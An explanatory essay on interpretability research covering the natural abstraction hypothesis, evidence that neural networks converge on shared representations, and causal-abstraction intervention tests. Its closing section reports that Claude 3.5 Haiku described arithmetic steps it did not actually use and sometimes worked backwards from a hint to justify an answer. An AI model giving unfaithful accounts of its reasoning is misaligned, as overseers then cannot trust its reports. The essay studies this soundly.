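Lang, Chan and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, reviewed an earlier version of the theory and found that its theorems didn't support several of its main claims. No theorem showed that many kinds of mind would learn the same abstractions, or that the abstractions were much smaller than the systems they summarised. Some theorems also applied only at infinite distance, so they could miss concepts people care about, such as a gear's rotation, which matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted these points. The 2025 theorem largely fixes the distance problem, because it applies to finite systems and bounds the errors, but the other two gaps remain.

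Wentworth also disputed the criticism that the results depend on how someone divides the world into parts. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. You can tell which side they are on from the position of either one, so this information is redundant. But physicists often describe a pair of particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. You can tell the side from the centre of mass but not from the distance, so the information is no longer redundant, although nothing physical has changed. Wentworth replied that space provides a preferred division, because things mainly affect their neighbours. This is a good reply for gases and gears, but it is less convincing for a concept like debt, which has no obvious location.

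Lang and colleagues also point out that two minds can have the same information in forms that are very hard to translate. Some functions scramble a number without losing any information but are practically impossible to reverse. If Bob stored the temperature scrambled in this way, the theorem would still count Alice's latent as a function of his, although in practice she couldn't recover the temperature from his version. The theorem therefore doesn't justify expecting people to recognise a network's concepts easily.

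The mathematics also doesn't show how to divide a natural latent into separate concepts. A gear's rotation speed and temperature are both redundant, so its natural latent includes both. But speed × temperature and speed ÷ temperature together contain the same information. A mind that used those two quantities instead could translate perfectly into human terms without having either human concept. Wentworth expects the useful abstractions to form a discrete set that excludes such mixtures, but Lang and colleagues found no theorem to support this.

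### Are everyday concepts natural latents?

Dogs are a harder case than temperature. In *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell note that one dog is not enough to reveal the general properties of dogs, since it might have three legs. They therefore use large random sets of perhaps 1,000 or 10,000 dogs as the parts. Each set would reveal roughly the same general properties, so those properties would approximately be a natural latent.

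That latent is very large, since it includes the information dogs' genomes have in common, which is about 1.2 gigabytes. People used the word "dog" long before anyone had heard of a genome, so someone who knows the word can refer to the latent while knowing only a little of its content. Two minds could refer to the same latent and know quite different things about it.

The definition also seems circular, because collecting sets of dogs requires already knowing which animals are dogs. Wentworth answers that clustering algorithms routinely handle this kind of circularity. An algorithm can start with a guess at the groups, calculate the typical properties of each, move every animal to the group it fits best, and repeat until the groups stop changing. But someone still has to choose which properties to compare, which Wentworth acknowledges is a separate problem. In the experiment with invented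 categories, the children tended to extend a category by shape and the network by size. Learners that weigh properties so differently could form different groups.

The best evidence that everyday concepts are natural comes from how quickly children learn words. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to divide 1,000 objects into those a word applies to and those it doesn't. If each labelled example ruled out half of the remaining possibilities, a child would need about 1,000 examples to find the right one. Children often need only a handful, so they must be considering only a small number of candidates. This is good evidence that people share candidate concepts. But people also share similar brains and senses, so fast word learning doesn't show how many of those candidates come from the world rather than from this shared biology.

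### Different senses and different goals

Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, argues that when minds share abstractions, they do so almost entirely because they are similar. He imagines two systems, identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. The first may form a concept of blue, while the second won't. Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis could make an exception for differences in sensors. But if they also make exceptions for differences in environment, memory and goals, they are left with the trivial claim that identical minds share concepts.

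Harwood uses a simple game to isolate the effect of goals. Two agents can each turn the squares of a six-by-six grid black or white. One scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making the central four-by-four square black and the rim white. Both have too little memory to store a separate rule for every square, so the first would benefit from a concept of the top half and the second from a concept of the centre, even though they have the same world, senses and memory.

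Wentworth replied that differences in senses matter less as minds become more capable. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but they have learned to detect and use both. Another commenter pointed out that some deafblind people understand speech by touching the speaker's face and can use the same concepts as everyone else. This shows that people can acquire a concept through different senses, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of mind, because a deafblind person has a human brain and learns from people who already have the concept.

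Wentworth accepts that if systems with different goals failed to converge on the same concepts, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis, as long as the goals require general abilities and the systems have them. The grid game requires very little general ability, so it isn't a counterexample. If both agents played on the same grid, each would also have a reason to learn the other's concept, because it would need to predict what the other would do.

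This reply makes the hypothesis harder to test, since a defender could explain any failure by saying the system wasn't capable enough. Researchers would need a measure of capability that doesn't depend on having human concepts. One option is how accurately a system predicts many unrelated things about its environment.

### Convergence that depends on the learner

In May 2026, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit proposed a more modest alternative, the convergent abstraction hypothesis. It holds that learners reach similar concepts from similar data under similar pressures, and that the concepts may diverge when those conditions change. Kulveit compares this with convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes separately because both have to swim fast. Squid also hunt in the sea but look very different, partly because they have no backbone, so an animal's shape depends on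 its ancestry as well as its environment.

Almost any mind faces some of the same pressures, such as the need to describe things compactly. Treating an apple as a single object replaces roughly 10²⁵ numbers with a handful. Kulveit therefore expects even aliens to share arithmetic, geometry and the concept of an object. He thinks they would also share categories such as containers and tools if they lived at a similar scale and did similar things. They would probably need to study people to acquire the concepts of money and promises.

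The two hypotheses explain much of the current evidence equally well. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so both hypotheses predict that the models will pick up many human concepts. Both also predict similarities between networks trained on much the same material. To tell the hypotheses apart, researchers need to change the conditions that learners usually share.

| Observation | If concepts are natural | If concepts are only convergent |
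|---|---|---|
| Networks trained on similar human data have similar concepts | Expected | Expected |
| Capable learners with very different senses have the same concepts | Expected | Expected mainly for very general concepts, such as objects |
| Learners form everyday human categories from data that people neither made nor selected | Expected | Less likely for categories that depend on human activities |
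| Capable learners with very different goals have the same concepts | Expected | Uncertain |
| Two learners' concepts still agree after a determined search for disagreements | Expected | Often false |

Ordinary photographs are a poor test of the third row, because people decide what to photograph and usually put it near the centre of the picture. Recordings from a camera drifting in the ocean would be a better test. If a network trained only on those recordings separated fish from seaweed as people do, human choices about the data would be a much less likely explanation for the match.

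There is already some evidence on the last row. Kulveit cites the disagreements between classifiers and people on adversarial images. He also cites Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-resolution classifier, whose more human-like errors suggest that a network's concepts depend on its design. This second point holds even if the classifier is less robust than its designers first reported. A defender of natural abstractions could reply that these classifiers are narrowly trained and have limited abilities, so the same test would be more informative on a much more capable system.

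Wentworth proposed training learners in a simulated world with known abstractions, then checking which ones they acquire. To separate the two hypotheses, researchers could simulate a gas and train one learner on molecules hitting a wall and another on sound travelling through the gas, giving each a different prediction task. If a simple readout recovered temperature from both trained learners but not from untrained controls, that would suggest different inputs and tasks can lead to the same information. The researchers would still have to check whether the learners used it. As of Lang and colleagues' 2023 review, nobody had carried out a major test of the hypothesis.

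### Temperature, money and fairness

The case for shared concepts is strongest for physical quantities and ordinary solid objects. A mercury thermometer, an electrical sensor and an infrared camera work in different ways but give much the same temperature. The motion of any small patch of a gear shows how fast the whole gear is turning. A mind that needs to predict such things has good reason to track these quantities, whatever senses it has.

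Natural-abstraction arguments are weaker for concepts that depend on convention, such as money. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* objected that heat spreads according to universal physical laws, whereas a category like "cakes" is made up. A banknote that a government has withdrawn is physically the same as it was the day before, but shops no longer accept it. A mind therefore needs the concept of money only if it has to predict people or others who use it. Language models have to predict what people write, so we should expect them to learn the concept, but that gives little reason to expect it in a mind that has never encountered people.

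Moral concepts are harder still, partly because it isn't clear what the parts should be. Suppose the parts are two large groups of people, and the latent is how they judge whether various actions are fair. If researchers divide people at random, both groups will give nearly the same average judgements, so the averages will meet the redundancy condition, but so will averages that have nothing to do with morality, such as the share of people who dislike coriander. If researchers divide people by country or century, the groups may disagree, and there may be no shared standard to recover. Wentworth is more confident that the things people care about, such as trees and other people, are natural abstractions than that human values are, because values can vary so much between cultures.

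Even if goodness is a natural abstraction, a network might apply a different concept. Another commenter on the same essay noted that "seems good but is actually bad" could also be a natural abstraction. A network could learn to recognise both what is good and what merely seems good to people. Examples labelled by people would rarely show which concept it was using, because people would label both kinds of case as good.

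## Are neural networks converging on one representation of the world?

Researchers can check whether existing networks are becoming more alike, rather than reasoning from the structure of the world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. In the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and vision networks and language models both recover the world behind them.

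The idea that neural networks are converging on one representation of the world combines two claims. The first is that networks become more alike as they become more capable, and the second is that this happens because they are approaching an accurate model of the world. The first could be true without the second, just as students who learn from the same faulty textbook will come to agree.

### Two measures of agreement

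Like RSA, the usual tests compare how two systems relate the same inputs to one another. In an example from Huh and colleagues, a language model represents the words "apple" and "orange" as about as similar to each other as a vision network represents pictures of the two fruits. The two main measures differ in how much of this pattern of similarities must match.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall geometry. For two networks given the same inputs, it is:

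CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X has one row per input and one column per unit of the first network, with each unit's average subtracted. Y is the same for the second network, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means the two geometries are identical apart from rotation and overall scale. A score of 0 means no unit in one network is correlated with any unit in the other.

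Mutual nearest neighbours measures only whether two networks place the same inputs close together. For each input, researchers list the *k* most similar inputs in each network and calculate the share that appears in both lists. The score is the average of these shares over all inputs.

Suppose one network places six words along a line, with "apple" and "pear" at 0 and 1, "hammer" and "spanner" at 10 and 11, and "cat" and "dog" at 100 and 101. A second network swaps the positions of the tools and the animals. Every word still has the same nearest neighbour, so with *k* = 1 the neighbour score is a perfect 1. The CKA score is only about 0.11, because the distances between the groups differ across the two networks.

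### The evidence for convergence

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training goal and data. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar representations, while weaker models varied more. The researchers then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as similar tended to belong to pictures that a vision model also represented as similar. Language models that matched vision models more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

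The highest score between a vision model and a language model was only 0.16. With 1,024 pictures and *k* = 10, the two models shared, on average, fewer than two of a picture's ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the gap is noise or a real difference. Some of the gap probably comes from information that captions leave out, such as whether an apple is red or green, and the scores rose when the captions were more detailed.

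"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why networks might converge. First, training a network on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them. Second, larger networks can get closer to the best representation, if there is a single best one. Third, training favours simple solutions, which would stop large networks from solving the same tasks in different, needlessly complicated ways. The third reason is important because Braun and colleagues showed that equally good solutions can have very different similarity tables, even in simple linear networks.

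### What would they be converging on?

Huh and colleagues describe one possible endpoint mathematically. They consider networks that learn to tell whether two observations tend to occur close together in time. In an idealised world, the similarity such a network assigns to two events *a* and *b* is, apart from a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = ln [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))]

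If red things and orange things each appear in 10% of scenes, they would appear together in 1% of scenes by chance. If they appear together in 3%, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is ln 3, or about 1.1. Suppose every event has exactly one picture and one description, and no two events share either. Any two pictures would then occur together as often as their descriptions do, so a network trained on pictures would learn the same similarities as one trained on descriptions.

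Real captions break this assumption, since many different scenes fit the caption "a dog on a beach". The argument still seems roughly right for colours. Huh and colleagues worked out how often colours occur together in photographs and compared the result with what language models had learned from text. Both arranged colours roughly as people perceive them, with similar colours close together.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks' representations align but treats the Platonic interpretation as unmotivated. It argues that representations can't converge on a probability distribution over events, because such a distribution is not a representation. The PMI table partly answers this objection, because it is a definite pattern of similarities that a network could come to have. But the proof that networks would reach that pattern applies only to the idealised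 world.

More seriously, similarity scores don't show what a network's activity represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a network produces the same pattern of activity when shown a dog and when shown a horse in poor light. The pattern might represent dogs, in which case the horse is an error, or it might represent anything that looks roughly like a dog. Two networks that respond this way to the same horses would score as similar in either case. Landau and Keren argue that the evidence fits a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. To find out what those structures represent, researchers would have to study how later parts of the network use them.

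### Why unrelated networks don't score zero

The similarity measurements can also mislead. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that a CKA score can rise simply because networks get bigger.

To see why, suppose that two networks each have *d* units and that *n* inputs produce completely unrelated random activity in them. Every unit has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the units vary independently. The true covariance between any unit in one network and any unit in the other is 0, but an estimate from *n* inputs will miss slightly, and the expected square of the error is 1/(*n* − 1). There are *d*² pairs of units, so the top of the CKA formula, written in terms of covariances, is about:

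d² / (n − 1)

The bottom compares each network with itself. The *d* variances contribute about *d*, and the estimated covariances between different units add about *d*²/(*n* − 1), for the same reason as before. This gives:

CKA for unrelated activity ≈ [d² / (n − 1)] / [d + d² / (n − 1)] = d / (d + n − 1)

| Units in each network | CKA with 1,000 inputs | CKA with 10,000 inputs | Neighbour score with 1,000 inputs, *k* = 10 |
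|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

Two unrelated networks with 4,000 units each would therefore look very similar in a test with 1,000 inputs. The neighbour score avoids this problem because its chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1), however many units the networks have.

Real networks usually have lower chance scores than the table suggests, because their units don't vary independently. For example, a network with 4,000 units whose activity effectively varies in only 50 directions has a chance score of about 0.05 with 1,000 inputs. But width can also exaggerate a real similarity. Gröger and colleagues prove that when two networks share a weak signal, their measured CKA can approach 1 as they get wider, even though the true similarity stays the same.

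Reporting the best score from many layers raises scores further. Comparing every layer of one network with every layer of another gives 100 comparisons if each has 10 layers, and about 1,000 if each has about 32. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest would be about 0.025 above the average for 100 comparisons and 0.032 above it for 1,000. The increase is usually smaller for real layers, but it still favours deeper networks.

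### Shuffling the pairs

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They keep the activity of both networks but pair each picture with a random caption instead of its own, which removes any real relationship. They repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers, for many different shuffles. A real score below the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores counts as zero, and the method rescales higher ones so that a perfect match is still 1. If the real pairs score 0.60 and that percentile is 0.50, the corrected score is (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.20.

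They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. Other measures of overall geometry also lost most of their trend, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. With more capable language models, the two models' representations matched better on which pictures were close together, but a version of CKA that concentrates on short distances showed no agreement on how close they were. Comparing video models with language models gave the same pattern.

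Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This describes their results better than the original hypothesis does. But failing to find overall convergence with these measures does not prove that there is none.

### Did the correction remove too much?

Two later studies question the conclusion that convergence is only local. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out that CKA, unlike mutual nearest neighbours, both covers the whole set of inputs and depends on exact distances. To separate these two properties, they linked all the inputs in each model into a minimum spanning tree, the network with the smallest possible total length, and counted the links that two models' trees shared. This overlap still increased with model capability after the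 correction, but the trend weakened when they also required the lengths of the links to match. They conclude that models converge more on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, than on the distances between them.

The evidence for the global part is weaker than it looks because the minimum spanning tree measure mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour measure. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, provided no two distances are equal. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared.

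Shi and colleagues also argue that the shuffling correction may have removed real global convergence. The correction compares the highest score across all pairs of layers in the real data with the highest score after shuffling, but these scores can come from different pairs. Suppose a small model has a best real score of 0.50 and a shuffled threshold of 0.10, which gives a corrected score of 0.44. A larger model has a best real score of 0.60, but a different pair of layers has a high chance score that raises the threshold to 0.40. Its corrected score is 0.33, which is lower than the small model's even though its real score is higher.

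They tested this on four families of language models. The table shows how consistently the highest CKA score with vision models rose with model size. A value of 1 means the score rose at every step, and −1 means it fell at every step.

| Family | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

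The correction removed or reversed the trend in the three families whose chance scores grew at least as fast as their real scores. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, either the middle or the last one, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

That seems right, although their results don't establish global convergence either. They tested only three sizes of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a statistically significant trend. The LLaMA-1 trend also reversed when they corrected each pair of layers separately before choosing the best, which they hadn't predicted. A different standard way of scaling the activations changed the BLOOMZ trend halfway through the model from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for nearest neighbours. The evidence for local convergence may therefore be weaker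 than the shuffling results suggest.

The score also depends on the number of pictures. In tests by Shi and colleagues, the typical neighbour score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 pictures to 0.0085 with 16,384. Koepke and colleagues had found a similar fall and concluded that the models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues reply that larger sets make the test stricter. With 256 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a beach photograph might include several kinds of outdoor scene. With 16,384, they might all be beaches, and the score would depend on whether both models place the same beaches closest to the photograph. Relative to chance, the score rose from about 2 times the expected level to about 14 times. The models therefore share some fine structure, but most of each picture's closest neighbours still differ between them.

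### Similar representations without similar reasoning

Even real similarity may have little to do with learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Untrained versions of the models had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, while the trained models had 0.612. These scores are hard to interpret because Usama and Chang didn't correct them for width. But the neighbour scores were also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435), and chance would give less than 0.01.

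The untrained models were a useful control because they had learned nothing about the world. Their similarity must therefore come from things such as their shared transformer design and the problems themselves. But this result doesn't refute the Platonic hypothesis, because training could first make models differ and then bring the most capable ones closer together. A shared design is also less likely to explain similarities between vision and language models, which receive different inputs.

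Usama and Chang also looked for signs that the models reasoned in the same way, and found three reasons for doubt.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Problems that few models solved, against problems that most solved | CKA of 0.897 against 0.830 |
| Layers before the "decision", against layers after it | CKA of 0.875 against 0.274 |
| Answers that changed after removing shared information about correctness | 1.5% to 5.5% |

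The first result is surprising if models become alike by representing the world correctly, because they were most alike on the problems they got wrong. The neighbour scores differed in the same direction. In mathematics, however, CKA was lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). Usama and Chang suggest that mathematical problems have fewer correct methods, so models that succeed are more likely to use the same one, but they haven't tested this. The CKA figures are also especially unreliable here because each group had only about 200 problems. With so few problems, unrelated activity in networks with 2,000 independent units would score about 0.91.

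The second result suggests that models process a problem similarly at first but then compute the answer differently. Usama and Chang placed the decision at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly, but the answer may be determined at a different layer. They also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another analysis, which is difficult to reconcile with 0.274.

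For the third result, they trained a classifier to predict from one model's activity whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. It was right 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information the classifier used changed few of the models' answers. The 1.5% figure rests on just five problems, the only ones all 14 models had solved, while the 5.5% figure comes from a larger set of 224. The result shows that models can share information without relying on it much. But information about a problem's difficulty needn't be part of the method for solving it, so the models could still reason alike.

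The study is better evidence against inferring shared reasoning from similar representations than it is for the claim that models reason differently.

### The missing step from networks to people

Even if networks are converging with one another, they might not be converging with people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that if models converge on a representation of the real world, and brains represent the same world, then models and brains should converge as well.

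If a network and a person both match the world almost perfectly, they must also closely match each other, but partial similarity doesn't carry over in the same way. When a network's similarities and a person's each have a correlation of 0.7 with some true set of similarities, the correlation between the network's and the person's could be anywhere from −0.02 to 1, because the two might capture different parts of the truth.

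Networks can also resemble one another for reasons unrelated to the structure of the world. People produced the photographs, captions and text used to train these networks, so their agreement doesn't show that they would develop human-like representations from other data. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that perform and reason like people, and favour designs that run well on existing computer chips. Both habits could make networks more alike even if very different kinds of intelligence are possible.

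A direct test is whether networks become more like people as they become more capable. López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies and concluded that the evidence broadly supports this, but the results are mixed. Antonello and colleagues found that larger models predicted brain activity better. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the benefit of size shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. Further improvements in predicting text didn't make the models better at predicting brain activity.

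In vision, however, more capable models were more like one another but not necessarily more like people. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues found that a model's size barely affected its agreement with people, and most of the accurate models that Athreya and Malladi tested made errors unlike people's.

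## Can interventions inside a network show that it uses a human method?

A similarity score can show that a network's activity contains certain information, but not what the network does with it. To find that out, researchers can change the activity and check whether the output changes as it would if the network used the proposed method.

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) describe a tiny network that computes a quantity its output doesn't depend on. The network adds three single-digit numbers. Its first hidden unit adds the first two numbers, its second adds all three, and its third copies the last number. For the input 1, 2, 3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3. A probe, a simple program trained to read a quantity from a network's activity, could recover the sum of the first two numbers perfectly from the first unit. But the output depends only on the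 second unit, so changing the first unit's value from 3 to 9 would leave the answer at 6.

Suppose another network has the same three units but gets its answer by adding the first and third. Probes would give identical results for the two networks, and their RSA score would be a perfect 1. But changing the running total to 9 would change this network's answer to 12, because this network, unlike the other, uses the running total.

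### Swapping one step of a calculation

Geiger and colleagues turned this idea into a general test, which has five steps:

1. Write the proposed method as a short program. Here, the program adds the first two numbers to get a running total, then adds the third.
2. Choose the part of the network that might hold the running total.
3. Run the network on 4, 5, 6 and save the activity of that part.
4. Run the network on 1, 2, 3, but replace the activity of that part with the saved activity.
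5. Make the same swap in the program. Its running total changes from 3 to 9, so its answer becomes 9 + 3 = 12. Check whether the network also answers 12.

Steps 3 and 4 make up an interchange intervention. If the network and the program give the same answer after every possible swap, for every step of the program, the program is a causal abstraction of the network. This means the program leaves out some of the network's detail, but its steps affect the answer in the same way as the matching parts of the network.

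A single swap is weak evidence. The table shows what the network would answer for 1, 2, 3 if the chosen part held different values.

| What the chosen part holds | Answer after a swap from 4, 5, 6 | Answer after a swap from 2, 6, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| The first number | 9 | 7 |
| The sum of the first and second | 12 | 11 |
| The sum of the second and third | 12 | 16 |
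| The sum of the first and third | 12 | 13 |
| The sum of all three | 15 | 17 |

An answer of 12 after the first swap is consistent with three different running totals, and the second swap distinguishes between them. Three digits from 0 to 9 give 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs to swap between. If every swap worked, the chosen part would have to carry the sum of the first two numbers, and the answer would have to depend on that sum as the program predicts. Any trace of the third number in that part would not affect the answer.

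Even then, the network might not have added the first two numbers yet. A part that held the 1 and the 2 separately would pass every swap too, because replacing them with 4 and 5 also gives 12. Experimenters can check for this by trying to swap the first number alone, which should not work if the network has already added it to the second.

### A real language model fits only in part

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) reports these tests on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that the researchers trained further until it added three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. Because such models usually spread information over many units, the researchers used distributed alignment search, an algorithm that looks for a rotation of the activity in which one group of directions serves as the running total.

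Up to layer 4 of GPT-2, researchers could separately swap each of the three numbers being added. By layer 11, they could swap only the total. In the layers between, the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the sum of any other pair, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number while it processes the second. But the fit in these layers was only partial, so GPT-2 doesn't simply finish one addition and then start the next.

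Researchers measure partial fit by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the program give the same answer. This accuracy can be high even when the program is not an accurate description of how the network works. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that gave the right answer for all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs. But its answer differed from the proposed program's after 6 of 32 swaps, an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25%.

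Pîslar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs, so they assigned each input to the hypothesis that fitted it best. In a second task, with 64 logical expressions, single hypotheses fitted at most half of the inputs perfectly, while combinations of two fitted 75% or 88%. Some of this gain comes from having more hypotheses to choose from, and the researchers used the results of the swaps to group the inputs. The explanation would be more convincing if a simple rule, such as the size of the first number, predicted which method GPT-2 uses for a sum.

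Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on BERT, a language model they trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". BERT got 88% of new pairs right, and swaps showed that it partly followed a logical procedure that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. A network that got only 46% right showed no sign of this procedure. However, the training data included the correct relation for each pair of phrases as well as for the whole sentences, and without those extra labels BERT's accuracy fell to about 55%. The result shows that a network can use these steps, but not that it would find them without the intermediate answers.

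### A flexible enough mapping fits any method

The search for a rotation raises the question of how freely researchers may redescribe a network's activity. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and one of its layers only copies them. Someone proposes that the network first computes whether the first number is odd. They redescribe that number as a pair (0–1, 2–3, 4–5 and so on) plus a label for odd or even. Then they run the network on 1, 2, 3 but replace the label with the one from 4, 5, 6. This changes the label from odd to even and the first number from 1 to 0, so the network answers 5, as the proposal predicts. Every other swap would work too, even though the redescription, not the network, separated odd numbers from even ones.

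Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this problem is general. If the mapping between network and program can be arbitrarily complicated, any program that solves a task passes the interchange test on any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all strings of text can.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so no information about the input disappears.
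- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the program's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

The second and third assumptions explain why the result holds. If each input leaves its own pattern in a layer, a mapping can in effect look up the input from its pattern and work out any step of any program for that input. After a swap, the mapping can pick a pattern that makes the network give whatever answer the program requires. Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are reasonable for modern networks but note that the second and third can fail.

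They also tested the problem in practice, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed program works out the order of the names, then uses that order to choose one. With a flexible mapping, Pythia models with random, untrained weights matched this program on 100% of swaps, even though they couldn't do the task. The test's false-match rate, in the sense used earlier for similarity scores, was close to 100%.

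Restricting the mapping to rotations helped. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the match under a rotation rose during training at about the same time as the model learned the task. But Sutter and colleagues found no principled reason to allow only rotations, since some networks seem to store information in more complicated ways. Researchers who restrict the mapping may therefore miss steps that a network takes, while those who allow too many kinds of mapping find steps that it doesn't take. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

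Another of their experiments suggests a way forward. The flexible mapping did badly when they fitted it on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names. It had apparently learned what to do with particular names instead of finding a step that the model uses for names in general.

### Judging a mapping by what it predicts

The theorem resembles an older argument, made by Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992, that a loose enough definition lets almost any physical object count as running almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and don't try to ban complicated mappings. They say a network implements a program under any mapping that passes the test, because the mapping does let someone control the network's answers. But they deny that every such program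 explains what the network does. In their view, a good explanation also predicts how the network will behave in untested cases.

In the main example, a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and has to say whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) also holds within the second. If the child solves this puzzle by judging each pair and then comparing the two judgements, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces, as long as the child can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child fails with the arrows, the method was narrower than it seemed.

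In networks too, a mapping that a researcher fits on some inputs and then leaves unchanged should still work on new names, objects and wordings. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite research by Huang and colleagues in which steps located with simple linear mappings helped to predict whether a model would get variants of a task right. One task was to judge whether a price lay between two numbers, and a variant changed the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

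This answer seems right, and it makes the interchange test much harder to pass. But it also means that whether a mapping is good enough depends on which new cases someone wants to predict. A mapping might work for any pair of English names but fail for sentences with three people. Anyone who claims that a network uses a human method therefore needs to state the range of inputs over which it does so.

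Geiger, Harding and Icard add that a state represents something only if it can be wrong, as well as carrying the information and being used by the system. If a network wrongly answers that two pairs match, a researcher can check whether the state representing "these two faces are the same" was wrong on that occasion. A proposed step that also accounts for the network's errors is more believable than one that fits only its correct answers.

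### How Claude adds and how it explains its answer

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic intervened on a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model took a step that a person might take, activating components for Texas that then helped to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced these components with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found that the model linked "Dallas" directly to "Austin", alongside the two-step route.

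The same model adds 36 and 59 along two paths, one for the approximate size of the answer and one for its last digit. The first path approximates the problem as something near 36 plus something near 60. The second path uses a component for numbers ending in 6 and 9 that is useful outside sums too. In a table of astronomical measurements, this component was active where an observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that the next number would be 45.

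When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the 1 instead. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer again within this longer conversation and found the same two paths. Anthropic suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but has to learn to do arithmetic internally without such guidance. If so, its explanation is evidence of how people describe addition, but only weak evidence of how the model adds.

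The same problem can affect the steps a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic reports that when Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that did not show up in its internal activity. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that led to that answer. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the internal ones.

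People's explanations of their own thinking can be wrong too. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that position could have mattered. Similarly, someone who says they added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 may have added 60 to 36 and subtracted 1. So if a person and a model describe the same method, that is poor evidence that they both use it, especially when the model learned from people's descriptions.

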